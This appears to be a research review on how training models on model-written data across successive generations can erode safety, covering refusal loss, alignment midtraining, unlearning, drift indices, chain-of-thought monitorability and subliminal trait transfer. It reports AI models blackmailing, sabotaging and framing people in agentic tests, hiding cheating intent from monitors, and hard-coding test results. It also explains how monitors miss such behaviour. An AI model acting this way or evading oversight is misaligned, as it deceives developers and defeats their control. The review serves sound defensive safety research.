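The benchmarks measure the loss of refusals, which is only one part of a model's values. They do not show whether the trained models would also deceive users or sabotage work. The reported figures are also close to a worst case, because the researchers discarded checkpoints that produced broken text more than 5% of the time, then chose the remaining checkpoint with the highest combined harm score on a separate set of questions.

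The choice of training prompts also matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause misalignment in early trials. But when they used a misaligned model to help select harmless prompts that would raise compliance, training on those prompts did raise it. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent".

| Training prompts | Method | Phi-4 14B | Qwen3 14B |
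|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 26% | 31% |
| 20 harmful | Off-policy | 94% | 97% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random harmless | Off-policy | 90% | 72% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random harmless | On-policy | 75% | 14% |
| Harmless, selected to raise compliance | Off-policy | 70% | 83% |
| Harmless, selected to raise compliance | On-policy | 70% | 53% |
| Harmless, screened to avoid raising it | Off-policy | 55% | 28% |
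| Harmless, screened to avoid raising it | On-policy | 47% | 23% |

Mixing in harmless prompts gave little protection, except to Qwen3 in on-policy training. Screening failed for Phi-4, whose compliance roughly doubled even on the prompts the method had rated safest. This result makes the early finding about random prompts less reassuring, at least for Phi-4.

Scores for school mathematics and for following instructions did not fall, so a developer who tested only capabilities after each round would have missed the problem.

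Safety can also decline when the aim is to improve a skill. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had trained on tasks they set themselves, mostly coding tasks. Safety scores fell in every model, although the generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers repeated one method, testing the model every 10 steps for 200 steps, and found that the decline was gradual. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level. The researchers compared each model with itself before training, so some of the decline might have occurred with any further training.

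Training a model on its own output does not always make it less safe. Such training improved alignment in *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, a preliminary Harvard course project. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani used 108 deliberately misaligned models to test seven methods of training a model to answer consistently. The results varied a great deal.

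### Model-written data as a tool for alignment

Developers also use model-written data to improve a model's values. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character and conduct the company wants. In constitutional training, models write documents and examples based on the constitution, and a new model trains on this text.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of such data at Anthropic. In their tests, a model working as an agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 model-written examples of good conduct in similar scenarios, which lowered the rate only to 15%.

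They then gave the model that wrote the examples an extra instruction, such as to be open about its uncertainty and respect rules, and removed the instruction before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%. The improved answers more often explained why the bad option was wrong. The method resembles off-policy self-distillation, but the instruction was chosen to bring out good conduct, a judge filtered the answers, and the teacher did not change after every update.

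In another dataset, which did not resemble the tests, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and Claude gave a considered answer. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens modelled on the tests, which had lowered the rate to about 1%. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without it, the rate was 19%.

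In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training also aimed to make the model harmless, so the result is weak evidence that the benefit would survive training that rewards harmful behavior.

Developers can add documents about aligned AI late in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), fine-tuned models that had seen such documents throughout pretraining misbehaved in 13.2% of tests, compared with 15.2% for models that saw them only at the end. In a lineage of models, a developer could therefore add the documents in each round without repeating all the pretraining.

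### When later training overrides the lesson

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a small amount of conflicting data can undo this kind of training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fair rules or by the lowest price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of model-written documents about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the price always led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

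In a second run, 164 of those assignments, or 2%, went to the cheapest crew rather than the one the charter required. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, its answers still described the charter correctly, and they expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as the first model's did. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

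The effect of training on the documents also carried over weakly to rules that the fine-tuning examples did not cover. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time after training on the documents, compared with 19% without them. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. Baines and colleagues cite work at OpenAI in which the effects of this kind of training tended to disappear after models were trained to reason.

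These findings are compatible with Anthropic's. Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with training that was consistent with them, and Baines and colleagues agree that the documents help when this is done. The main experiment by Baines and colleagues used a simple invented setting, usually with one run per condition, and Anthropic may have better methods than the public ones they copied. Still, in a large set of model-written coding or business tasks, 2% of the examples could easily reward the wrong motive.

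### Distillation after unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove a dangerous ability by training a model to fail at selected tasks while keeping its other skills, but a little fine-tuning usually brings the ability back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that distillation can make the removal last longer. They suppressed the ability in a teacher model, then trained a student with random starting weights to match the teacher's output probabilities. The student learned the teacher's other skills and was much slower to regain the suppressed ability.

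A student's starting weights affected how quickly it could learn a skill its teacher lacked. In one test, researchers trained two students to imitate a model that had never learned Korean. One student started with random weights and the other had already learned Korean. Both came to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, but the second relearned Korean much faster than the first learned it. Tests of a model's outputs can therefore miss abilities it could quickly relearn.

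Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random weights

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains 6% of a random one. A larger α makes the removal last longer, but the model then takes more computation to repair. In tests on very small models, the method at its strongest matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much computation. On Gemma-2-2B, the method made hazardous knowledge harder to recover, but the model's score on a general knowledge test was 4.88% lower.

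The order of training steps can matter for good conduct too. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) argue that distilling a model before aligning it can remove rare but desirable behaviours, which are then hard to restore through alignment training. They recommend aligning the larger model first, then distilling it. Neither study covers a long lineage in which each student model teaches the next.

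### Measuring drift from the starting point

Another approach is to measure how much a model's answers change over time. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine four measures, each between 0 and 1, into a Goal Drift Index:

index = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

The semantic part compares the meaning of a new answer with that of the original model's answer, using lists of numbers that represent the text. The distributional part measures how far recent answers as a group have moved. The structural part covers length and layout, and the lexical part covers word frequencies. The researchers set the weights and a warning threshold of 0.44 using examples that people labelled as drift or no drift.

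A run stops if the index passes the threshold or if an answer breaks all of its explicit constraints, such as a rule against made-up facts. It also stops if quality seems likely to fall well below its earlier best, if quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row, or if the run reaches the maximum number of cycles, usually 15 to 20.

Sahoo and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks. Average quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness, and the average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. The model broke no constraints in coding or mathematics. The truthfulness tasks produced 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications, although their average index was well below the threshold. The explicit checks found problems that the average index did not reflect.

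The index also responds weakly to some large changes. Two texts with unrelated meanings get a semantic score of about 0.5, which adds only 0.19. If they share no words, the lexical part adds another 0.12. So an answer on the wrong subject, in entirely different words, could score 0.31 if the other two parts did not change. Deleting "not" from a safety warning would barely affect the index, even though a harmless switch to bullet points could raise it noticeably.

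The experiment is weak evidence that the safeguards would work in training. Each cycle gave the model a new prompt based on feedback, and the paper describes no change to the model's weights. The experiment had no comparison run without monitoring, so the safeguards may not have caused the low drift. The paper also gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a measure of drift cannot reveal a fault the original model already had.

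### What to test, and when to stop

After each round, a developer should test the model's refusals of harmful requests, its behavior in tasks where it can take actions, and its ordinary capabilities. The tests of behavior should include conflicts between a stated principle and an easier or more profitable choice, because questions about values did not reveal the change that Baines and colleagues found. If the developer has tried to remove an ability, they can briefly try to retrain it in a copy of the model to check whether it is really gone.

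Some tests should be kept out of training. After training on scenarios like the blackmail tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. In a later study of simulated workplaces, Anthropic found new failures in leading models, such as altering records and hiding a code change, so the set of tests needs regular additions.

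Testing only at the end of a round may be too late if the round is long. Phi-4 lost most of its refusals within 80 updates, and a round of fine-tuning can include thousands. A short test of refusals every few dozen updates would take little compute compared with the training itself.

The reference should be one fixed model, normally the last one that people examined thoroughly before the lineage began. Sahoo and colleagues also measure drift from the initial model, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed. Suppose a developer allows compliance to rise by up to 3 points over the previous generation. A lineage whose compliance rises by 2 points per round would pass every time and be 20 points worse after ten rounds. It would fail in the second round if it were compared with a fixed reference. Comparing each model with the previous generation still helps find the round in which a fault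 appeared.

The developer should keep the reference model's weights as well as its scores, so that new tests can be run on it with the same judge, prompts and sampling settings. The reference model may have faults of its own, so the developer should also set absolute limits for the most serious behaviours.

None of these studies tested stopping rules on successive retrained models, so the exact limits are a matter of judgement. With 440 questions and a reference model that complies with 31% of them, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 6 points between two equally safe models. The developer should stop the run if compliance rises by more than that, and test with more questions if the rise is smaller. The developer should also check each category of harm separately, because the average could hide a rise in compliance with requests about weapons.

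One confirmed case of serious misconduct, such as blackmail or sabotage, should stop the run even if the average has improved. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a model that misbehaves in 1% of scenarios has a 5% chance of passing 300 of them in a row. A high drift index or a sudden change in style is a reason to pause and read the answers. While the run is stopped, the failing model should not write or grade any training data.

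## Keeping the student's written reasoning readable

A model's code can pass every check because the model wrote the expected results into it, and a test of behaviour may not reveal this. Many leading models write a chain of thought before they answer, which a developer or another model can read for signs of such cheating. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read the chain of thought were much more effective in almost every setting studied than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

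According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning favours whatever reasoning helps a model reach a rewarded answer, so the text tends to contain thinking that the model uses. In distillation, by contrast, the loss counts every token of the teacher's reasoning, so a student can lower its loss by writing a likely next word whether or not it needs that step to reach the answer.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

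Faithfulness is how closely the chain of thought reflects what produced the answer, and monitorability is how well a reader can use the chain of thought to detect a given behaviour. Suppose a doctor asks a model which drug caused a symptom and mentions that most colleagues suspect drug A. The model answers A, though it would have chosen B without that remark. If its reasoning includes "most colleagues suspect A", a monitor can detect the influence. The model may also write that the patient's age was decisive, although it would have given the same answer at any age. The chain of thought is then monitorable for the colleagues' influence but not fully faithful, and a reader who trusted it would wrongly expect age to affect the model's answer for the next patient.

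Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured both. For faithfulness, a second model tried to predict the first model's answer to a similar question, with and without its chain of thought. If a is the share of correct predictions,

faithfulness = (a with reasoning − a without) / (1 − a without)

If the reasoning raises correct predictions from 60% to 72%, the score is 30%. For monitorability, they used a version of a score from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which in its simplest form is

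monitorability = share of real cases flagged × share of other cases not flagged

A monitor scores 0.86 if it flags 90% of the answers that a hint influenced and passes 95% of the others, and it scores zero if it flags every answer.

### How distillation could make reasoning harder to trace

No published study appears to compare a teacher and its student on the same monitorability tests, so the evidence for each possible problem is incomplete.

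| Possible problem | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The student copies the look of steps it does not compute | Partly measured: students copy habits, but the effect on monitoring is unknown |
| The developer shortens or drops the teacher's reasoning before training | Partly measured: accuracy falls, and other ways of shortening reasoning can reduce monitorability |
| The student inherits the effects of past pressure on the teacher's reasoning | Conjectured |
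| Steps become too hard for a human reader to check | Conjectured |
| The reason for a habit lies in an earlier model | Partly measured for one teacher and one student, conjectured for longer lineages |

### Copied habits and invalid steps

Phrases that make reasoning look careful pass easily from teacher to student. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, made a series of teachers by averaging the weights of a model that reasons at length and a model that answers briefly:

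teacher = (1 − λ) × reasoning model + λ × short-answer model

As λ rose from 0 to 1, the teachers stopped reasoning at length, and their students' use of words such as "wait" and "recheck" closely tracked this decline. The students had only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and most picked up the teachers' style of reasoning without their ability to solve problems. In 41 of 54 combinations of teacher and student, the student solved fewer maths problems than before training, partly because long answers ran into the length limit.

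Kim and colleagues could also largely suppress the style. LoRA training had changed each student's weight matrices in 16 directions, and removing about half of these directions reduced the reflective words to between 0.2% and 10% of their earlier rate. In several settings, however, removing random directions worked nearly as well, so the style does not always have a distinct place in the weights.

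Checking final answers does not prevent a student from learning bad habits. Developers sometimes show a model the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it, as STaR did for problems the model had failed. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this step on its own. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write two sets of solutions to 935 maths problems, one from the problems alone and one with each answer in the prompt and a request to arrive at it. They kept only the correct solutions and trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

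On 500 competition problems, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, about the same as the original model. The copy trained on solutions written with the answer in view scored 78.9%. On olympiad problems, the two copies scored 71.7% and 44.4%. Solutions written with the answer in view stated it in the first fifth of the reasoning 47.4% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the others. The copy trained on them picked up this habit, stating the answer that early in 48.7% of its own solutions even though its prompt didn't contain it. The other copy did so in 36.5%.

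The request to justify the answer caused most of the harm. When the prompt showed the answer with a more neutral instruction, the drop in scores on the competition problems shrank from 16.2 points to about one. Scores did not drop on multiple-choice knowledge tests, which don't require a derivation. Lee and colleagues did not measure monitorability, but reasoning written towards a known answer is a poor record of how anyone would find that answer.

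Models can also give correct answers with invalid steps even when all their training examples are valid. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial school maths problems. A program wrote the training solutions and checked every step of the models' solutions, so the experiment involved no stronger teacher.

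Correct answers nearly always came with valid reasoning on problems as long as those in training, but 31.6% of correct answers on the longest problems had invalid reasoning. Over half of the invalid solutions had no errors of form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. For example, a solution might use the number of animals in each marsh when it needs the number of glands in each animal, and still get the right sum because both numbers are 21.

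Some models even benefited from training on reasoning that made no sense. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on solutions taken from unrelated problems. It never wrote a valid solution, but it still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, mainly the shorter ones. Lightly shuffling the words in the training solutions hardly affected accuracy at any length, although again no solution passed the checks.

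These models were tiny and the problems artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to large models. But valid reasoning became less common as the problems got harder, and a developer who gives each generation harder problems than the last could face the same problem. A verifier that checks only final answers would let invalid solutions with correct answers into the next student's training data.

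### Models before and after distillation

The closest evidence to a teacher-student comparison comes from comparing students with their own undistilled versions. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with the versions that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. At each step of the reasoning, they converted the model's internal state into word probabilities and counted the model as settled once the right answer's probability passed 0.3. They then checked whether the written reasoning had also reached the answer.

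Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the written reasoning and the model's internal estimate agreed at only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal estimate had stopped changing while the model kept writing what looked like reasoning. Much of the text in these steps probably had no effect on the answer, since replacing it left accuracy almost unchanged.

Distillation had no consistent effect on overall agreement. It rose by 0.056 for the 14-billion-parameter model, barely changed for the 7-billion one and fell by 0.106 for the 32-billion one, though a single benchmark caused most of that fall. The kind of mismatch changed more clearly in the largest model. The share of mismatches in which the model kept writing after the estimate had settled fell from 57.6% to 37.4%, while the share with strong disagreement between the internal state and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.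 A monitor a developer tuned on the undistilled model might therefore look for the wrong problem. But the method only estimates when an answer forms and does not test whether a monitor can detect misconduct.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, added hints to difficult science questions. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did so in 54.3%. Neither model is the other's teacher, and their training differed in many ways, so the gap is not evidence about distillation in particular.

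### Shortened and missing reasoning

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute to train on and teaches students to write at length, so developers have good reason to shorten it. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had two teachers each write about 280,000 correct solutions. Other models then rewrote the reasoning to between 8.6% and 21.0% of its original length. Students trained on the shortened reasoning wrote outputs 3 to 19 times shorter, but those trained on the full reasoning were the most accurate in every comparison.

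A 9-billion-parameter student, for example, scored 86.6% after training on the full reasoning and 83.4% or 81.7% after training on shortened versions. The best student trained without any reasoning scored 78.1%, and some of these students kept writing until they reached the length limit. Griot and colleagues measured accuracy and cost but not monitorability.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues did measure monitorability, but they used reinforcement learning to shorten a model's own reasoning rather than a teacher's text. They trained each of three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in three ways: with a hard length limit, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. They tested the target-length models at three targets, which gave 15 settings.

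Faithfulness fell in 11 of the 15. In Olmo3-7B, a target length cut the reasoning by about 70% and lowered the faithfulness score from 38.4% to about 21%. But a hard limit cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% without lowering the score, and the reward for relative shortness cut it by 65% while raising the score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

The losses occurred mainly because models answered less consistently. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for only 1% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a medium target length, it predicted diabetes in about half of its answers for prediabetic patients and a quarter of its answers for patients with normal glucose. The reasoning still emphasised glucose, but a reader could no longer use it to predict the model's answers.

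Shortening the reasoning mostly preserved monitorability. When a user's known views influenced an answer, the monitorability score never fell by more than 0.08, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. When medical questions contained misleading suggestions, the score usually fell by 0.1 or less, but at the shortest target length it fell by more than 0.2 in all three models. In Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The shortened reasoning either left out the suggestion or mentioned it without presenting it as the reason for the answer.

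The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on the reasoning's final length. This should concern developers who compress a teacher's reasoning by 80% or 90%, since a 70% cut hurt Qwen3-4B. It is still unknown whether compressing the training text has the same effect as reinforcement learning.

Some researchers want the student to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. In *Masked Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student to produce a 4-billion-parameter teacher's solutions when given only 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of the teacher's reasoning. They aimed to move the computation into the student's weights. To the extent that this works, there is less written reasoning to examine, and the developer would depend more on activation probes, which measure a model's internal state.

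### Pressure on an earlier model's reasoning

A reward that penalises suspicious thoughts can remove them from a model's written reasoning without removing the behaviour. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models penalised for planning to cheat learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. OpenAI has therefore committed not to apply such pressure directly to its leading models' reasoning.

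Companies have nevertheless accidentally graded models' chains of thought during training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI reported similar accidents and concluded that they were unlikely to have substantially affected how well its models' reasoning can be monitored. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accidents would otherwise have caused.

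If such a model later becomes a teacher, its students imitate reasoning that the reward has already shaped, even though a developer could truthfully say that no reward was ever applied to the students' own reasoning. No experiment has tested this. The closest evidence comes from *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a model on maths reasoning that a stronger model had restyled. The fine-tuned model's monitorability fell from 0.94 to 0.68, although the data contained no examples of evasion.

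### Steps too hard to check, and habits from earlier models

Even complete and honest reasoning is of little use to someone who cannot follow it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, separate two sources of error in a monitor. The information gap is its error in working out from the reasoning what the model will do. The elicitation error is its error in judging whether that action has the property of interest, such as cheating. They prove that a monitor's accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most

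√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

where both errors are divergences of the kind used in distillation. If they add up to 0.02, the shortfall is at most 20 percentage points. More difficult reasoning could increase both errors, because a reader may misunderstand the steps and may also be unable to tell whether the resulting proof or program is sound.

Some indirect evidence supports this concern. Anthropic found in 2025 that chains of thought were less faithful on average when the question was harder. OpenAI found that monitors generally do better when they are larger or reason for longer, so a stronger model might be able to follow reasoning that a person cannot. But the developer would then rely on a model that may share the student's mistakes. None of these studies has followed a lineage to the point where its reasoning became too hard for people to follow.

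A reader may also understand every step but not know why the student takes it. For instance, if a faulty reward taught a teacher to mention goblins, its student might mention them too, although nothing in the student's own rewards explained the habit. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) offers a way to investigate such habits by comparing the probabilities that the teacher and the original student assign to each sentence the distilled student writes. If the teacher assigns a sentence a much higher probability than the original student does, the sentence probably came from the teacher.

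*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gives evidence that students inherit more than wording. The researchers ranked the sentences in 128 pieces of a teacher's reasoning by how much attention they received in each model. The correlation between the teacher's and the student's rankings rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after it. Both methods examine only one teacher and its student. In a longer lineage, the teacher may have learned a sentence from an earlier model whose weights the developer no longer has.

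### OpenAI's evaluations

OpenAI's monitorability tests consist of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Intervention tests change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can identify why the answer changed. Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and check whether the monitor can identify which steps the model took. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict a measurable fact about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

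Most of the reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. However, monitorability was very low on one test of whether models adapt their judgements to please a user. During two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little.

OpenAI also trained a series of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of 100. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. Choosing the smaller model requires extra computation or a small loss of ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A successor is often larger than its predecessor, so it can do more of its reasoning internally for each token it writes.

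Another set of tests measures whether models can control their reasoning when told to, for example by writing it in lowercase. A model that cannot do this would probably also struggle to hide things from a monitor. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, 13 models followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Larger models followed them somewhat more often, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning lowered the rate. OpenAI said it would report the results in the documents that accompany its new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Low control is only partly reassuring, because reasoning can become uninformative even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. Anwar and colleagues saw this happen in training that put no pressure on the reasoning.

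### Training that improves monitorability

Some ordinary training makes reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. One had already learned from R1's output. The table shows the average change in monitorability. The second column gives the change from the best score in the first 300 steps.

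| Training tasks | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types together | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The gains came mostly early and depended on the tasks. Problem-solving and monitorability did not reliably improve together, and very hard tasks brought almost no gain. A late stage of instruction-following also helped, raising the peak score of the model distilled from R1 to 0.57, compared with 0.42 for training on the other tasks alone. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, and found no sign that the models relied more on their reasoning. The training may therefore make hints easier to spot without making the reasoning more faithful.

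Developers can also train for monitorability directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that carries information about the answer that follows. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt earns

reward = log(probability of its answer given its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that answer given each attempt's reasoning)

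divided by the answer's length. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning in three other attempts. The average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If every attempt contains only "let me think carefully", the answer is equally likely after each of them and the reward is zero.

Two additions make the method safer. It concentrates on the least informative attempts, and it penalises any change in the answers that a given piece of reasoning leads to. Without the penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning.

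Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which lowered its average monitorability on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. Their method recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in tokens, but it recovered only 23.6% of the loss on competition maths. They also trained a model that had learned to conceal cheating on coding tasks. A monitor caught 1.4% of its cheating before this training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Simply making the reasoning longer raised detection to only 3.9%. A language model assigned the science and maths scores, so they are not evidence that people could follow the reasoning.

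Jia and colleagues leave the reward unchanged but change how the model learns from it. During each update, one of their methods stops the training signal from strengthening direct connections between the prompt and the answer. This encourages the model to pass information from the prompt through its written reasoning. In tests on models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, their methods made cheating and the use of hints more visible in the text.

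Self-distillation can serve the same purpose. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher extra guidance to explain how a hint or other change in the prompt affected its answer, then trained the student to write the same explanation without the guidance. They tested off-policy and on-policy versions of this, as well as reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning when a model judge rated it highly. All three methods generally improved the scores.

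They also showed that the usual score can be too generous. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 60% of the time with a hint and 30% without it, and a monitor detects the hint's influence in 60% of the cases where the model gives that answer with the hint. At least half of those answers would not have occurred without the hint. The monitor may have caught all of these if its detections fall mainly on them, but only 20% if its detections fall mainly on the other answers. The usual score is based on the first case, which is the upper limit. In one test of a 4-billion-parameter model, training raised the score based on the upper limit by 12.45 points but lowered the score based on the lower limit by 6.22.

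### Safeguards in each round

The developer should not select training examples for how careful their reasoning looks. Words such as "recheck" can spread without improving accuracy, and a model judge may reward them. Any other part of the system that scores final answers should not see the reasoning. The accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI are a reason to check automatically during training that it doesn't, instead of relying on a written policy.

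Training for monitorability seems to conflict with that advice, since it deliberately puts pressure on the reasoning. However, the method of Anwar and colleagues rewards reasoning that contains information about the answer, rather than reasoning that lacks suspicious thoughts, and it gives the model no feedback from a monitor that it could learn to satisfy. Rewards based on a judge's opinion carry more risk. In either case, the developer should evaluate the result with a monitor and tasks that were not used in training.

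The teacher should write its solutions without seeing the answer. If it fails to solve a problem, the developer can sample more attempts or leave the problem out. Lee and colleagues found that if the teacher has to see the answer, telling it to derive the solution first recovers about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. They also measured how much more often a teacher states the answer early when it can see it, and used this to predict the accuracy loss before training, to within about 3 points for a new model family.

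The developer should keep the teacher's raw reasoning even when the student trains on a shorter version. The developer can then see which steps the compression removed and train another student on the full text for comparison. Tracing a sentence to its source also requires the teacher's weights and the student's weights from before distillation.

Developers should test every generation with the same monitorability tests and the same monitor they used for its teacher. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of OpenAI's monitorability datasets and the code for its score (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so outside developers can run many of the same tests. The comparison should include reasoning of similar length, since a student may score lower only because it writes less. It should also include some problems harder than those in training. Where a test uses hints,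 the developer should report both limits from Fu and colleagues' analysis.

As with the refusal tests, a fall of a few points on a small test may be chance. If a student scores clearly below its teacher, the developer can let it reason for longer or ask it follow-up questions. OpenAI found that follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used a hint, improved detection, mainly because of what the model wrote in its new chain of thought, not what it told the user. If the score stays low, the developer should not approve data for the next generation based on what a monitor finds in that student's reasoning.

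## Checking what the student carries inside

Reading a model's chain of thought can't reveal a trait that the text never mentions, such as a preference for owls passed on through lists of numbers. Researchers therefore also look at activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text. In a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each layer produces about 4,000 activations for every token.

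A direction is a pattern across a model's activations that is associated with some trait or concept. Researchers usually find one by subtracting the average activations without the trait from the average activations with it. An activation probe measures how far a model's activations lie along a direction, which can show that a trace of the trait is present. Steering adds the direction to the activations to test whether it can change what the model does.

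### An owl preference over ten generations

Most experiments on subliminal learning stop after one student, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed the trait for ten generations. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 questions and answers, and every answer named the owl. This model, generation zero, continued 30,000 short lists of random numbers, and a filter kept only the replies made up of digits and punctuation. Generation one was a fresh copy of the original model fine-tuned on those replies. It wrote the numbers for generation two, and so on to generation ten. The researchers ran three such lineages, each from a separately trained teacher.

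They then asked each model 20 new questions that called for a choice of animal, such as which species a podcast should cover, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. The teachers named the owl every time. Generation one named it in 55.6% of answers and generation ten in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. Almost half the effect disappeared at the first step, the only step where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers.

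The probe used the difference between each teacher and the original model. For teacher r,

dᵣ = average of [h(teacher r) − h(original model)]

where h is the activation at the end of the prompt and the average covers 20 separate questions about animals. To score one lineage, Vo and colleagues added the differences for the other two lineages' teachers and scaled the sum to length one, which gave a direction v. The score of any model in the lineage is then

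score = v · [h(model) − h(original model)]

For example, suppose activations had only two numbers and the other two teachers differed from the original model by (3, 4) on average. Scaled to length one, this difference gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). A teacher that differs by (3, 4) scores 5, and a student that differs by (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, or 40% of the teacher's score. Because v comes only from the other lineages, a student can't score well just by sharing a quirk of its own teacher.

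The probe score fell more slowly than the owl answers. At layer 24 of 28, generation one kept between 71% and 80% of the teacher's score, and generation ten still had 56% to 58%. A curve fitted to the first seven generations predicted the next three almost exactly. If the curve continued to hold, generation one hundred would still have 45% of the teacher's score, but ten generations are too few to show whether the trait eventually disappears.

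### A trait that tests of behaviour miss

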